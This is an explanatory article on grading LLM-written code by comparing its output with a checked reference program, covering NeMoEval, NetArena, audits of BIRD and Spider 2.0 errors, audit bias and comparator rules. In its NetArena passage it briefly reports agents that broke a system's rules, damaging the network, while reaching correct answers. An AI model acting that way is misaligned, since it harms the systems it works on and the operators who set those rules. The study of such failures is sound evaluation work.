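# Grading LLM-generated code against a manually validated reference program

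## How generated code is graded against a checked reference program

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can answer a question about data by writing a short program for a computer to run. For example, a shop owner asks about last year's orders in plain English, the model writes the database code, and the database returns a number. To find out how often such answers are right, researchers compare the program's output with the output of a second program for the same question, which people have written or checked. This second program is sometimes called a golden snippet, golden answer or gold query, but "reference program" is the neutral term.

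Every use of the method has the same parts. The query is the request in ordinary language. The test data are the database, files or input values on which both programs run. The candidate program is the model's code, and the reference output is what the reference program returns on the test data. A grader compares the candidate's output with the reference output and gives a verdict of "answered" or "not answered". The grader can be a person or another language model, but the cheapest is a comparator, a fixed rule written in code that determines whether two outputs count as the same.

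### One query and four candidates

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a table with four rows.

| Customer | Year |
|---|---|
| Ana | 2025 |
| Ben | 2025 |
| Cho | 2025 |
| Ana | 2024 |

The query is "How many customers ordered in 2025?" The reference program keeps the 2025 rows, counts the different customer names in them and returns 3. In SQL, it is `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025`. The LLM generates four candidate programs, and a comparator passes each one only if it returns the same value as the reference program.

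| Candidate | Code | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row counter | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025` | 3 | answered |
| All-years counter | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders` | 3 | answered |
| Name lister | `SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2025` | Ana, Ben, Cho | not answered |
| Fixed 3 | `SELECT 3` | 3 | answered |

The row counter gets the right number only because nobody ordered twice in 2025, and the all-years counter gets it because Ana's 2024 order adds no new name. Fixed 3 gets it without reading the table. The name lister finds exactly the right customers but doesn't count them, so it is the only one of the four that fails, though it is arguably the closest to the reference. Whether it should fail depends on how the output is used. Someone reading a screen can count three names, but a spreadsheet that expects a number can't use them.

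A false acceptance is a verdict of "answered" for a candidate that did not answer the query, and a false rejection is a verdict of "not answered" for one that did. Both definitions depend on what counts as answering the query, which can mean two things in the shop's case. If stating the right number for this table is enough, the comparator has made no false acceptances. If the program must also do what the user asked on next month's table, all three acceptances are false. The error rate also depends on the denominator. Under the stricter meaning, with the name lister also counted as a failure, the false acceptances are three out of three accepted candidates but three out of four candidates that did not answer.

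### NeMoEval, step by step

Mani, Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2023) made early and unusually simple use of the method in NeMoEval, a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule) introduced in *Enhancing Network Management Using Code Generated by Large Language Models*. They wanted network operators to be able to ask for what they need in English instead of learning many specialized tools. The model received the query and a description of how the network data were laid out, but not the data themselves, and wrote code to be run on the data afterwards. This kept private addresses away from the model, and the size of the network was not limited by what would fit in a prompt. The data were graphs, with nodes for devices and edges for the connections between them.

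The team first developed 24 queries about network traffic, drawing on what trial users had asked, and 9 about running a data-centre network, including planning its capacity. For the traffic queries, it generated artificial graphs with random edge weights. For the others, it used an example data set from Google, a graph of 5,493 nodes and 6,424 edges.

With the help of human experts, the team then created a reference program, called a golden answer, for each of the 33 queries and stored it in a dictionary file for the benchmark to look up. The team also sorted the queries into easy, medium and hard by the complexity of their golden answers, so these labels describe the reference program more than the question.

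The model received a query and wrote a program to answer it. NeMoEval ran that program on the network data, ran the golden answer, and compared the results. The program passed only if the results matched. The benchmark logged the generated code, the golden answer, the comparison and any execution errors so that the researchers could see what had gone wrong.

The scores are now out of date. GPT-4 did best when writing Python with NetworkX, a graph library. Its code matched the reference on 21 of 24 traffic queries (88%) and 7 of 9 data-centre queries (78%). It matched on every easy and medium query in both groups, but on only 5 of the 8 hard traffic queries and 1 of the 3 hard data-centre queries. Across the four models in the results (GPT-4, GPT-3, text-davinci-003 and Google's Bard), the averages with NetworkX were 68% on traffic queries and 56% on data-centre queries. When the researchers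 put the graph into the prompt and asked for the answer directly, the average on the traffic queries was 23%.

All four models are long out of date, but the finding that scores depended heavily on things other than the model is less dated. GPT-4's score on the same traffic queries fell from 88% to 50% when it had to write SQL, and to 38% when it had to use pandas, a Python library for tables.

With NetworkX, the four models failed 52 of 132 tests, and Mani and colleagues sorted those failures by type. Most are errors such as bad syntax, attributes that do not exist in the graph, or wrong function arguments. Only 7 of the 52 fall under "wrong calculation logic" or "graphs are not identical", labels that suggest the program finished but returned a wrong result. Comparing outputs, the delicate part of the method, therefore probably decided few of these failures. A model's score depends more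 on that comparison when its code crashes less often.

A small case study in the same work retested Bard on three data-centre queries it had failed. With five attempts at each query, Bard produced a match on all three. The measure used is pass@5, an instance of pass@k, which is the estimated chance that the grader accepts at least one of *k* attempts. It is a generous measure because the benchmark uses the reference output to identify a matching attempt, and an operator with a new question has no reference output to help choose among the five programs.

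### What came after it

Writing the reference programs takes the most time. In *MeshAgent*, Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) expanded the same design to 240 queries in three areas of network management. They estimate that creating and validating a reference took about an hour and a half per query, or some 360 hours in total. Network engineers at a large cloud provider, asked to write solutions to their own questions, also took more than an hour and a half on average.

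*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), NeMoEval's direct successor, originally named NetPress, avoids most of that labour by generating queries and references together. People first write a program by hand for each of six basic operations: add, count, update, remove, list and rank. The system then picks operations and devices at random, fills in a sentence template to make the query, and joins the matching programs to make the reference. For example, if it picks "add" and "count", the query might be to add a port to a certain switch and then count its ports, and the reference is the "add" program followed by the "count" program.

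This makes larger test sets possible, which narrows the margin of error. NetArena gives the 95% margin for a pass rate *p* over *N* queries as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). By this formula, GPT-4's 28 passes out of 33 on NeMoEval have a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. With 5,000 queries, the margin is under 1.5 points whatever the pass rate. However, a mistake in the hand-written "count" program carries over to every reference program that uses it.

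NetArena also changes the comparison for data-centre queries, checking whether two graphs have the same structure but requiring lists and text to match exactly. It separately checks for damage to the network, such as a new switch with no connections, because some agents broke the system's rules while reaching correct answers. Agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B averaged between 13% and 38% on its large query sets. Those models date from 2024, so these figures are also out of date.

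Comparison with a reference has become somewhat less important for grading tasks that change a network's configuration. *NetConfBench* (2026), a draft before the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, bases its primary score on test cases that check whether the emulated network behaves as it should after the change. It still uses comparison with reference configurations as a diagnostic, mainly when those tests fail. There is no common practice yet. Du (2026) complains in *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents* that benchmarks in this field use incompatible task formats, validation methods and metrics, which makes their results hard to compare.

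### Unit tests, text similarity and judging without a reference

Unit tests, text similarity, and judging without a reference also grade generated code, but each omits part of the method. Unit tests pair chosen inputs with expected results that somebody has written down, so no reference program has to run. Text similarity compares the generated code with the reference program without running either. *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (2025), for example, reports how many lines of a standard answer reappear in the generated one and how much editing separates the two. On the shop's query, such a score would be too high for the row counter, whose text is nearly the same as the reference's, and too low for a correct program in Python. Judging without a reference uses only the query and the code. For *CoSQA* (2021), at least three annotators read each pair of a web search and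 a function and decided whether the function answered the search.

The choice among these methods can change a score greatly. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) had models fill in functions removed from published research code and graded the results in three ways. Of GPT-4.1's functions, 42.9% passed unit tests, human graders marked 32.1% completely correct, and a language model given the golden answer marked 7.1% completely correct.

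### From a match to a conclusion

A match is a fact about two runs of two programs. Getting from there to a claim about the query takes four premises.

1. The query has one right answer.
2. The reference program computes that answer.
3. The grader accepts exactly the outputs that state the answer the reference computed.
4. A candidate that agrees with the reference on the test data would also agree with it on other data.

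The conclusion "this answer is right" needs the first three. "This program does what the user asked" needs all four.

Let *D* be the test data, *A*(*D*) the right answer to the query on those data, and *R*(*D*) and *C*(*D*) the outputs of the reference and the candidate. If the reference is correct, *R*(*D*) = *A*(*D*). If the grader also works, it accepts the candidate if and only if *C*(*D*) states *R*(*D*), and therefore *A*(*D*). This argument covers only *D*, so it does not show whether the candidate would be correct on other data.

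The claim that the program does what the user asked covers every permitted input *D*′. It therefore needs the fourth premise, *C*(*D*′) = *R*(*D*′), which computer scientists call semantic equivalence when it holds for every permitted input. The earlier premises must also hold for *D*′, so the query must have one right answer there and the reference program must compute it. The reference program `SELECT 3`, for example, would give the correct output for the shop's four rows but would be useless as a standard for any other table. An expert who checks the reference output without reading the reference program can therefore support the claim about the answer, but not the claim about the program.

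Whether a grading error is a false acceptance or a false rejection depends on which premise fails. A query with several right answers can cause false rejections. For example, one NeMoEval query asks for a unique colour for each group of addresses with the same prefix, and any set of distinct colours is correct. The reference program uses one particular set, so a comparator that requires the same colours rejects a correct program that uses others. Acceptance is still safe in this case, because a program that matches the reference's colours has also answered the query.

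The two hard queries that Mani and colleagues give as examples also seem to allow more than one correct answer. One asks for nodes to be clustered into five groups, and the other asks for capacity to be balanced after a switch is removed. Some of the answers graded as wrong may therefore have been correct, although the error counts suggest at most about seven such cases.

An ambiguous query is worse than one with several correct answers, because it can make the grader accept wrong programs as well as reject correct ones. If the shop's owner starts 2025 in April and the reference program starts it in January, the grader can falsely accept programs that start in January and falsely reject those that start in April. More exact wording helps, as in the later MeshAgent set, where a version of the clustering query names the method, k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into a given number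 of groups.

A query may not state every requirement, though. Zhou and colleagues, in the MeshAgent study, found that operators short of time leave out requirements they consider obvious. In one of their examples, the query was to remove a packet switch so that capacity stayed balanced. The model's code deleted the switch but left its ports attached to nothing, which broke a rule of the data centre. The query didn't mention ports, but an engineer would have known to remove them, so whoever writes the reference program has to build that knowledge into it.

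A wrong reference makes the comparator accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. If the shop's reference left out `DISTINCT`, it would still return 3 on the four rows, and nobody would notice. If Ben had a second order in 2025, it would return 4. The comparator would then accept the row counter, which makes the same mistake, and reject a program that correctly returns 3. This is why experts spend hours checking references, and why two evaluators in *Pseudo2CodeQA* (2026) run every reference against its tests before it enters the benchmark.

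A grading rule can cause false acceptances if it is too loose and false rejections if it is too strict. Suppose the correct answer is 3. A comparator that searches the output for the character "3" also accepts 13. One that requires a bare whole number rejects "3 customers", which is a false rejection if the user only wanted to read the answer. Human and language model graders can make both kinds of error too.

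When the premise about other data fails, it can cause only false acceptances. A second order from Ben exposes the row counter, which then returns 4 while the correct reference still returns 3. A new customer whose only order was in 2024 exposes the all-years counter, and a new customer in 2025 exposes Fixed 3. As long as the first three premises hold, one mismatch on any table shows that a program does not do what the user asked, but a match leaves every other table untested.

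The claim about the answer is weaker, and it isn't enough for a benchmark, because the reference output already contains the number of customers who ordered in 2025. People use the score to predict how the model will do on other data and other queries, and for that purpose Fixed 3 is worthless and the row counter is a hazard. A shop owner with these orders may need only this answer, so the row counter's 3 would be good enough, but the owner has no reference program to check it against.

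## Writing, checking and correcting the reference program

A comparator cannot detect a mistake in the reference program, because it checks the candidate's output only against the reference output. Somebody has to catch the mistake while writing and checking the reference, or later in an audit of the finished benchmark. Audits of the main database benchmarks have found so many mistakes that correcting them changes which system ranks first.

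### Who writes references, and what a check can prove

Human experts helped write NeMoEval's references. People also write the references for the main text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test how well a system turns English queries into SQL. For BIRD, one of the most widely used, two annotators independently wrote SQL for each query, and an expert then reviewed the result.

*Pseudo2CodeQA* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the problem description, pseudocode outline, reference program and tests for each of 300 programming tasks. Two evaluators ran the programs against their tests and fixed small faults by hand, such as a wrong variable name or an incorrect test. They used a model such as GPT-4 or Gemini to fix failures that needed a new approach to the algorithm. A second evaluator reviewed every change and ran the tests again.

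Each reference has a label that records how it was produced. "Runnable" means the draft passed all its tests unchanged, "LLM-Modified" means it passed only after a model helped revise it, and "Human-Modified" means a person corrected it. The labels do not rank references by reliability. A "Runnable" program has passed tests written by the same model that wrote the program. If the model misread the task, the program and the tests can contain the same mistake, which only an evaluator who reads the description carefully will notice.

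How much a check proves depends on what the checker does. Without `DISTINCT`, the shop's reference program still runs and returns a plausible 3, and a colleague who counts the 2025 customers by hand also gets 3. The mistake shows up only if the colleague writes a second program from the query alone and someone runs both programs on a table where one customer ordered twice in 2025. Deriving the answer independently is the strongest of these checks, but it needs data on which a right and a wrong program give different results, and it fails when both people share a mistaken belief.

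### Errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two benchmarks whose makers had already checked them. Each item consists of a query, any note supplied with it, the reference and the database. BIRD Mini-Dev has 498 distinct items selected from BIRD's development set. Spider 2.0-Snow is a harder benchmark whose databases average 812 columns, and the audit covered the 121 of its 547 items with public references.

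The examination had three steps. First, SAR-Agent, a reviewing agent built on OpenAI's 2025 model o3, investigated every item. For up to 30 rounds, it wrote a short SQL query to test one aspect of the reference, ran it on the database and used the result to choose the next test. It then wrote a report. Second, two of the researchers independently checked every item the agent had flagged, looking up facts and running their own tests. All four researchers discussed any disagreement. Third, the researchers searched the same databases for other items with the same mistakes. For BIRD, they also added errors that a team of SQL experts at Arcwise had found earlier.

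One BIRD task is to find the percentage of cards without power that are in French. The reference query joins the cards table to a table of translations, so each card appears once per translation, and the result is 12.97%. SAR-Agent counted each card once and found 31,053 without power, of which 14,892 had a French translation, so the right answer is 47.96%.

The audit found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider items (62.8%). Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four patterns, and one item can show several.

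| Error pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference does not match the wording of the query | 77 | 37 | The query excludes the end values of a range, but `BETWEEN` includes them |
| The reference misreads the database | 152 | 44 | An event's budget is spread over several rows, and the reference does not add them up |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | The reference leaves out Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap or more behind the leader |
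| The query is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables |

An example of the first pattern is a Spider query for the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database function `ST_POINT` takes the longitude first, but the reference program puts the latitude first, so it looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. The program runs without an error, and its output would look normal unless the reader considered how hot the Gulf is in July. As a result, candidates with the correct coordinate order fail, while those with the same mistake pass.

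A BIRD item shows how independent annotators can miss an error in the domain knowledge they are given. The question is which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. According to the accompanying note, "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", so the reference sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. If one school has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and another has 280, 10 of them in kindergarten, the reference ranks the first school higher, although the second has more pupils in grades 1 through 12 (270 against 240). A second annotator who trusted the note would have written the same SQL. It is also debatable whether a model that follows the note has made a mistake, since the note is part of its input.

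The two headline rates therefore count ambiguous queries and faulty notes as well as wrong reference programs. At least 185 BIRD items (37%) and 58 Spider items (48%) were not marked as ambiguous but have some other fault. The reviewers read the agent's reasons before judging, which may have made them more likely to agree. But items that the agent passed got much less attention, so the audit probably missed some errors. The Spider figures describe the benchmark as of August 2025, and its makers updated the references that October.

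Still, these are very high rates for benchmarks that had been through expert review. Spider 2.0 had corrected 45% of its items in a first round of validation and only 5% in a second. The drop could mean that few errors remained, but it could equally mean that the checkers were unable to detect the remaining ones.

### What correction did to the scores

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 items at random from BIRD's 1,534-item development set and corrected them. They changed 48, rewriting the reference in 41, the query in 19 and the note in 17. In six they also added data to the database, because wrong SQL was getting the right result by luck. They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on both versions.

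Twelve systems scored higher after correction and four scored lower. The changes ranged from −4 to +19 points, or from −7% to +31% in relative terms. On average, correction turned 16.4 rejections per system into acceptances and 8.0 acceptances into rejections. Ranks moved by five places on average and by as many as nine.

The researchers also scored the systems on a version in which people had corrected only the references, not the queries, notes or data. Results for seven of the 16 systems show how much the kind of correction matters. The numbers are execution accuracy, the percentage of items on which the system's result table matches the reference's, with the system's rank among the 16 in brackets.

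| System | Original items | References corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1st) | 69 (13th) | 71 (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2nd) | 71 (7th) | 69 (11th) |
| GSR | 66 (4th) | 75 (3rd) | 68 (13th) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6th) | 75 (3rd) | 81 (1st) |
| CHESS | 62 (7th) | 80 (1st) | 81 (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14th) | 70 (10th) | 75 (5th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15th) | 58 (15th) | 52 (16th) |

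The result for CHESS is solid because it ranks first, alone or tied, in every corrected version. Its score rises by 18 points even when the queries keep their original wording, so clearer queries are not the main reason for its gain. The old references had caused its correct answers to be marked wrong. GSR's fall from 4th to 13th is much less solid, because GSR rises to 3rd when only the references are corrected.

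Exact ranks on 100 items are unreliable anyway. The formula NetArena uses gives each score a margin of error of about nine points either way. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because all the systems answered the same items, but systems a point or two apart are practically tied. GSR fell nine places in the full correction even though its score rose by two points.

The evidence that correction reshuffled the whole leaderboard is stronger. Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. The correlation between system rankings on the 100 original items and on the full development set was 0.85, so the sample represented the leaderboard well. The correlation between rankings on the original and corrected versions of those 100 items was 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation when only 16 systems are ranked.

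Much of the damage came from a mistake as small as the one in the shop example. On 12 items, CHESS went from rejected to accepted when only the reference was corrected, and on 11 of them its SQL had matched the corrected reference all along. In five of the 12, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. SFT CodeS-15B made the same omission on two of those five, so its wrong answers were accepted while CHESS's correct ones were rejected.

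### Why people kept the final decision

SAR-Agent flagged 274 BIRD items, and the reviewers confirmed at least one of its reasons for 228 of them, a precision of 83%. On Spider they confirmed 70 of 79, or 89%. SAR-Agent also caught 138 of the 161 flawed items that Arcwise's experts had found (86%), and found 42% more flawed items in total than they had. A review cost 44 cents per item on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider.

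These results support using the agent to find possible errors more strongly than they support letting it decide what to correct. On BIRD, 46 of its flags were wrong, so applying every correction automatically would have changed 46 items for bad reasons. Some disputes are also about what the person asking meant. For example, BIRD has questions about "his post" on a website where one person can write a post and another can edit it. Jin and colleagues judged that "his" refers to the author, but running SQL could not have shown that. Models newer than o3 may well make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to interpret ambiguous questions like these.

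To correct items, the team had the agent review each one first. If the agent flags a problem, the annotator either revises the item and sends it back to the agent or asks an SQL expert to decide. If the agent flags nothing, the item can pass without expert review. This saves a lot of expert time, but any error the agent misses stays in. Judging by the Arcwise comparison, it misses about one in seven errors.

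A correction needs as much checking as the original reference, because people also introduce errors while correcting. In July 2025, the Spider 2.0 team reworded the queries of 71 of the 121 items to remove ambiguity. The share of flawed items fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, a difference of four items, and the rewording introduced new errors into six. One of those six queries asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths in collisions with and without helmets. Under the new wording, this percentage is calculated by dividing deaths by collisions, so it can exceed 100% if several people die in one crash.

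### Defects that appear when the reference runs

Some wrong references can be found without an agent and with little expertise. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran the references from Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 reworded queries from the Spider benchmark, on the databases they were written for. One query asks for the mobile phone number of the student named Timmothy Ward. The reference searches for `timmothy` and `ward` in lower case, but the database stores the name with capitals. The reference therefore returns an empty table, so a model that finds the phone number fails and any program that returns nothing passes.

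Another reference query is meant to find the car model that saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, which sorts character by character, so "9" comes after "30". The reference query returns a Citroën, while an LLM's query that first converted the text to numbers returned a Mazda. A third reference query is meant to list professionals who have given a treatment that cost less than average. It joins the professionals to the treatments without matching each treatment to the person who gave it, so it returns 15 names instead of 5.

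An empty table could survive for years in Spider, a popular benchmark, partly because the original scoring rule compared the structure of the SQL and ignored the literal values in it, so the spelling of a name did not affect the score. The error began to matter when researchers started comparing outputs. References written for one grading method may therefore not be good enough for another.

Two SQL experts then ran 153 of the references, seeing only the query, the database layout and the reference itself, and judged 51 defective. Nine of these had a name or other value in the wrong case, seven compared or sorted numbers stored as text, and two lacked a join condition. A short script could look for these three kinds of defect, which make up about a third of the total. Seven more had a wrong or reversed filter, which a person has to read the query to find. For example, one selects the dogs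 whose owners did *not* spend more than 1,000 on treatment.

Running the reference on its own database does not expose every error. One reference, meant to find students who have both cats and dogs, returns the first names that appear among both cat owners and dog owners. It gives a wrong answer if two different students, one with a cat and one with a dog, share a first name, which never happens in the supplied database. Tools that search for data on which two programs disagree, such as SpotIt and EvalPlus, have exposed other wrong references.

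### The bias from auditing only failures

Checking every reference takes a lot of work, so researchers often check only the items their model failed. This finds many errors for the effort, but it biases the corrected score upwards.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 queries and 10 of the references are wrong. The model is actually right on 72 of the 90 queries with correct references and on 8 of the other 10. One of its two wrong answers in that second group matches the wrong reference. The comparator makes no mistakes of its own.

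| | 90 sound references | 10 wrong references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 72 accepted | 1 accepted, wrongly | 73 |
| Failed items corrected | 72 accepted | 8 accepted rightly, 1 wrongly | 81 |
| All items corrected | 72 accepted | 8 accepted, all rightly | 80 |

The raw score is 7 points too low because the wrong references reject eight right answers and accept one wrong one. An audit of the 27 failed items restores the eight right answers but misses the wrong one, which passed because the model and the reference made the same mistake. The corrected score is therefore 81, one point above the true score of 80.

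In general, let *s* be the number of right answers graded against sound references, *r* the number of right answers marked wrong because the reference is wrong, and *m* the number of wrong answers marked right for the same reason. The raw score is *s* + *m*, the score after a failures-only audit is *s* + *r* + *m*, and the true score is *s* + *r*. The audited score is therefore too high by exactly *m*. Here that is only one point, and the audited score is much closer to the true score than the raw one is. But *m* is larger for a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, as SFT CodeS-15B did with `DISTINCT`. Comparisons between models can be further off, because auditing only one model's failures would give it eight points over an equally good model.

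The expert check by Liu and colleagues indicates roughly how many wrong references an audit of only the failed answers misses. They applied a strict test to answers from four models and collected every answer it rejected, and an AI reviewer flagged 73 of the 508 queries as probably having a defective reference. Experts then checked all 73, plus random samples from the rest, without knowing which group each reference came from.

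| Group of queries | Queries | Checked | Defective | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI reviewer | 73 | 73 | 40 | 40 |
| Some answer rejected, but no flag | 130 | 40 | 8 | 26 |
| No answer ever rejected | 305 | 40 | 3 | 23 |

The estimates add up to about 89 defective references, or 17.5% of the benchmark, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. About a quarter of these defective references belong to queries where none of the four models ever failed. That share is uncertain because it is based on three defects in a sample of 40, but it is unlikely to be zero.

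The same study shows how much auditing only the rejected answers can change a result. Liu and colleagues measured how often a system that may decline to answer still answers wrongly. With a model called Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, this happened on about 20% of all queries under the strict test. The figure fell to about 5% after the AI reviewer checked the rejected answers and excused those it blamed on the query, the reference or the test data. When two other SQL experts judged both accepted and rejected answers, it was 17%. The AI reviewer and the experts may have had different standards, so the one-sided audit may not explain the whole gap. But the experts judged 15% of the accepted answers to be wrong, and an audit of only the rejected answers could not have found those errors.

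Checking only the failures is still a sensible way to find wrong references. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran ten systems on BIRD's development set and had people examine the 278 queries that no system solved. A considerable fraction had wrong references. They advise users of such systems to review any SQL that runs but is marked incorrect. However, a query with a wrong reference counts as solved if even one system makes the same mistake, so the unsolved queries can't be used to work out how common wrong references are or what the true scores would be.

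### How closely GBV-SQL's makers looked at its passes

*GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest score corrections. GBV-SQL is a text-to-SQL system in which a model translates its own SQL back into English to check it against the user's question. It scored 79.6% on Spider's development set, less than its makers had expected, so they looked for errors in the benchmark. They found faults in the reference SQL, the questions and the data, such as stray spaces in a flight database that make some of the reference SQL fail. After they removed the flawed items, the score was 96.5%.

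They describe the audit inconsistently. In one place they say they reviewed all the failed items, and in another that two students independently inspected every item, with a third settling disagreements. The two students agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The audit found 183 errors in failed items and 62 in passed ones, so it covered at least some passed items.

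The arithmetic suggests the team also removed the flawed passes. The development set has 1,034 queries, so 79.6% is about 823 passes and 211 failures. Removing 183 failures and 62 passes leaves 761 passes among 789 items, which is 96.5%. Removing only the failures would give 96.7%. Either way, about 28 failures remain, which does not match the 37 genuine failures Chen and colleagues report.

GBV-SQL's audit covered passes as well as failures, but it seems to have checked the passes less closely. It found errors in 87% of the failures and 7.5% of the passes. Some difference is natural, because a wrong reference causes failures. But in the group where no model ever failed, Liu and colleagues' experts found 3 defective references and 7 underspecified queries out of 40, or 25%. Spider-Realistic's rewording may have made its queries vaguer, which would explain part of this. Missed errors among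 the passes would have little effect on GBV-SQL's score, which would still be about 96% if a quarter of its passes were flawed and removed.

The verdicts on the failures matter much more. Judging by the experts' findings, about 54% of the queries with at least one rejected answer had a defective reference or were underspecified, far below GBV-SQL's 87%. If the 54% rate also applied to GBV-SQL's 211 failures, about 97 would be genuine and the score would be near 89%. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of queries and the definitions of an error differ. But members of the team that built GBV-SQL excused its failures, while the experts in the other study did not know which references had caused a rejection.

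### References drafted by the model under test

When a model drafts the references and is then graded against them, the same mistake can appear in both a reference and the model's answer, so the wrong answer is accepted. Suppose a model drafts 100 references and gets 10 wrong, and human validators correct six of those. When the same model is tested, it repeats its original mistake on three of the four remaining items and makes a new one on the fourth, so three of its wrong answers are accepted. A second model answers all four items correctly, and all four answers are rejected. The four wrong references therefore shift the gap between the two models' scores by seven percentage points in favor of the model that drafted them.

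*Pseudo2CodeQA* is open to this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the references and then got the highest score of any single model, 4.31 out of 5 against 4.20 for the runner-up from OpenAI. A pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.78. The benchmark may favour Gemini, or Gemini may have been the best of the models tested. Any advantage from drafting the references didn't make the pipeline's programs fully correct, since they passed 84.6% of their tests in a human evaluation of 100 tasks.

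Research on models that write their own tests, mostly outside code, has found that they tend to favor themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which mainly covers translation, each model ranked itself first compared with the ranking its peers gave it. The bias came partly from writing the test material and partly from grading the answers. But in *Silencer* (2025), which used seven models both to generate benchmarks and to take them, some models did worse on model-written benchmarks than they should have. An executable reference that people have checked leaves less room for such bias than a translation does, but it can still contain misreadings that the checkers missed.

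Using a model to correct references carries the same risk if any of the systems being tested uses that model or a closely related one. None of the 16 systems that Jin and colleagues re-scored used o3, the model that ran their reviewing agent, but ten used GPT-4o, which is from the same company. Having a person decide on each correction reduces the risk.

The simplest protection is to draft the references with a model that will not be evaluated. When that is no longer possible, labels like those in *Pseudo2CodeQA* allow a partial check. If Gemini leads other models by much more on its unchanged drafts than on the drafts that people corrected, shared mistakes are a likely reason. The check is only partial because people mostly correct references for harder tasks, so the two groups differ in difficulty as well as authorship.

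## Deciding whether two outputs are the same

Even with a perfect reference program, a comparator can reject a correct answer because it is in a different form. Whoever writes the comparator must decide which differences between two outputs to ignore. This choice matters more now than it did for NeMoEval, because newer models' code crashes less often. In *UniQL*, Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the references for BIRD's 1,534 development queries in 15 other SQL dialects and classified the failures of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested. In SQLite, BIRD's original dialect, only about 4 of the model's 616 failures came from bad syntax or misused functions, so the comparison of results probably decided most of the others.

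### Text, values and missing data

The simplest comparator checks whether two outputs are the same string. If the reference output is `3`, it rejects `3.0` and `3` followed by a space. Most comparators therefore convert the text to a value first, and the programming language's rules about equality then apply. In Python, the whole number 3 equals the decimal 3.0, but neither equals the text "3". Python also treats `True` as equal to 1. If only one customer had ordered in 2025, a program that returned `True` to mean that somebody had ordered would pass as a correct count.

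When a model answers in prose, the comparator also needs a rule for finding the answer. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphGym, a set of 202 tasks about networks. Models solve the tasks in prose or in code, and for prose answers the comparator reads only the text between two answer tags. GraphWiz, a model trained specifically on graph problems, beat the general model LLaMA-2-7B partly because LLaMA often left out the tags, so some of the gap in their scores came from formatting rather than reasoning.

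Two programs that both correctly return a missing value can fail to match because tools represent missing values differently. A database stores a missing number as `NULL`, which Python's database tools usually turn into `None` and the table library pandas often turns into `NaN` ("not a number"). `None` equals itself, but under the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, `NaN` equals nothing, not even another `NaN`.

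A comparator can avoid this by converting every kind of blank to the same marker, but it should not convert blanks to zero. Suppose the shop's owner asks for each customer's average order value in 2024. Ben placed no orders that year, so his average is blank. A zero would mean he placed orders worth nothing, and would lower any overall average that included it.

### Rows, columns and duplicates

The best-known rule for comparing tables is execution accuracy (EX), the score used for BIRD. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), which introduced BIRD, defines it as

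EX = (1/*N*) · Σ 𝟙(*V*ₙ, *V̂*ₙ)

*N* is the number of queries, *V*ₙ is the reference's result for query *n*, and *V̂*ₙ is the candidate's. The function 𝟙 equals 1 if the two results are the same and 0 otherwise, so three matches on four queries give an EX of 75%.

The formula does not define when two tables are the same, and later papers use incompatible definitions. *ReToolSQL* (2026) converts each output to an unordered set of rows and describes this as consistent with BIRD's official procedure. Gao and colleagues describe BIRD-style scoring the same way. According to *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), however, any difference in row or column order counts as a failure. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes a third rule, which ignores order unless the query specifies sorting. "EX" scores from two papers can therefore be based on different rules,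 unless both papers used the official code.

A set has no order and keeps only one copy of each row, so comparing outputs as sets hides differences in order and in the number of repeated rows. Suppose the shop's owner asks for the value of every 2025 order, largest first, and the orders were worth 50, 50 and 20.

| Row | Reference | Candidate that sorts the wrong way | Candidate that drops repeats |
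|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | (no row) |

Compared as sets, all three outputs equal {20, 50}, so both candidates pass, even though the first has the order backwards and the second is missing a sale. Comparing multisets, which ignore order but count repeats, catches the missing sale but still accepts the wrong order. Comparing ordered lists catches both mistakes.

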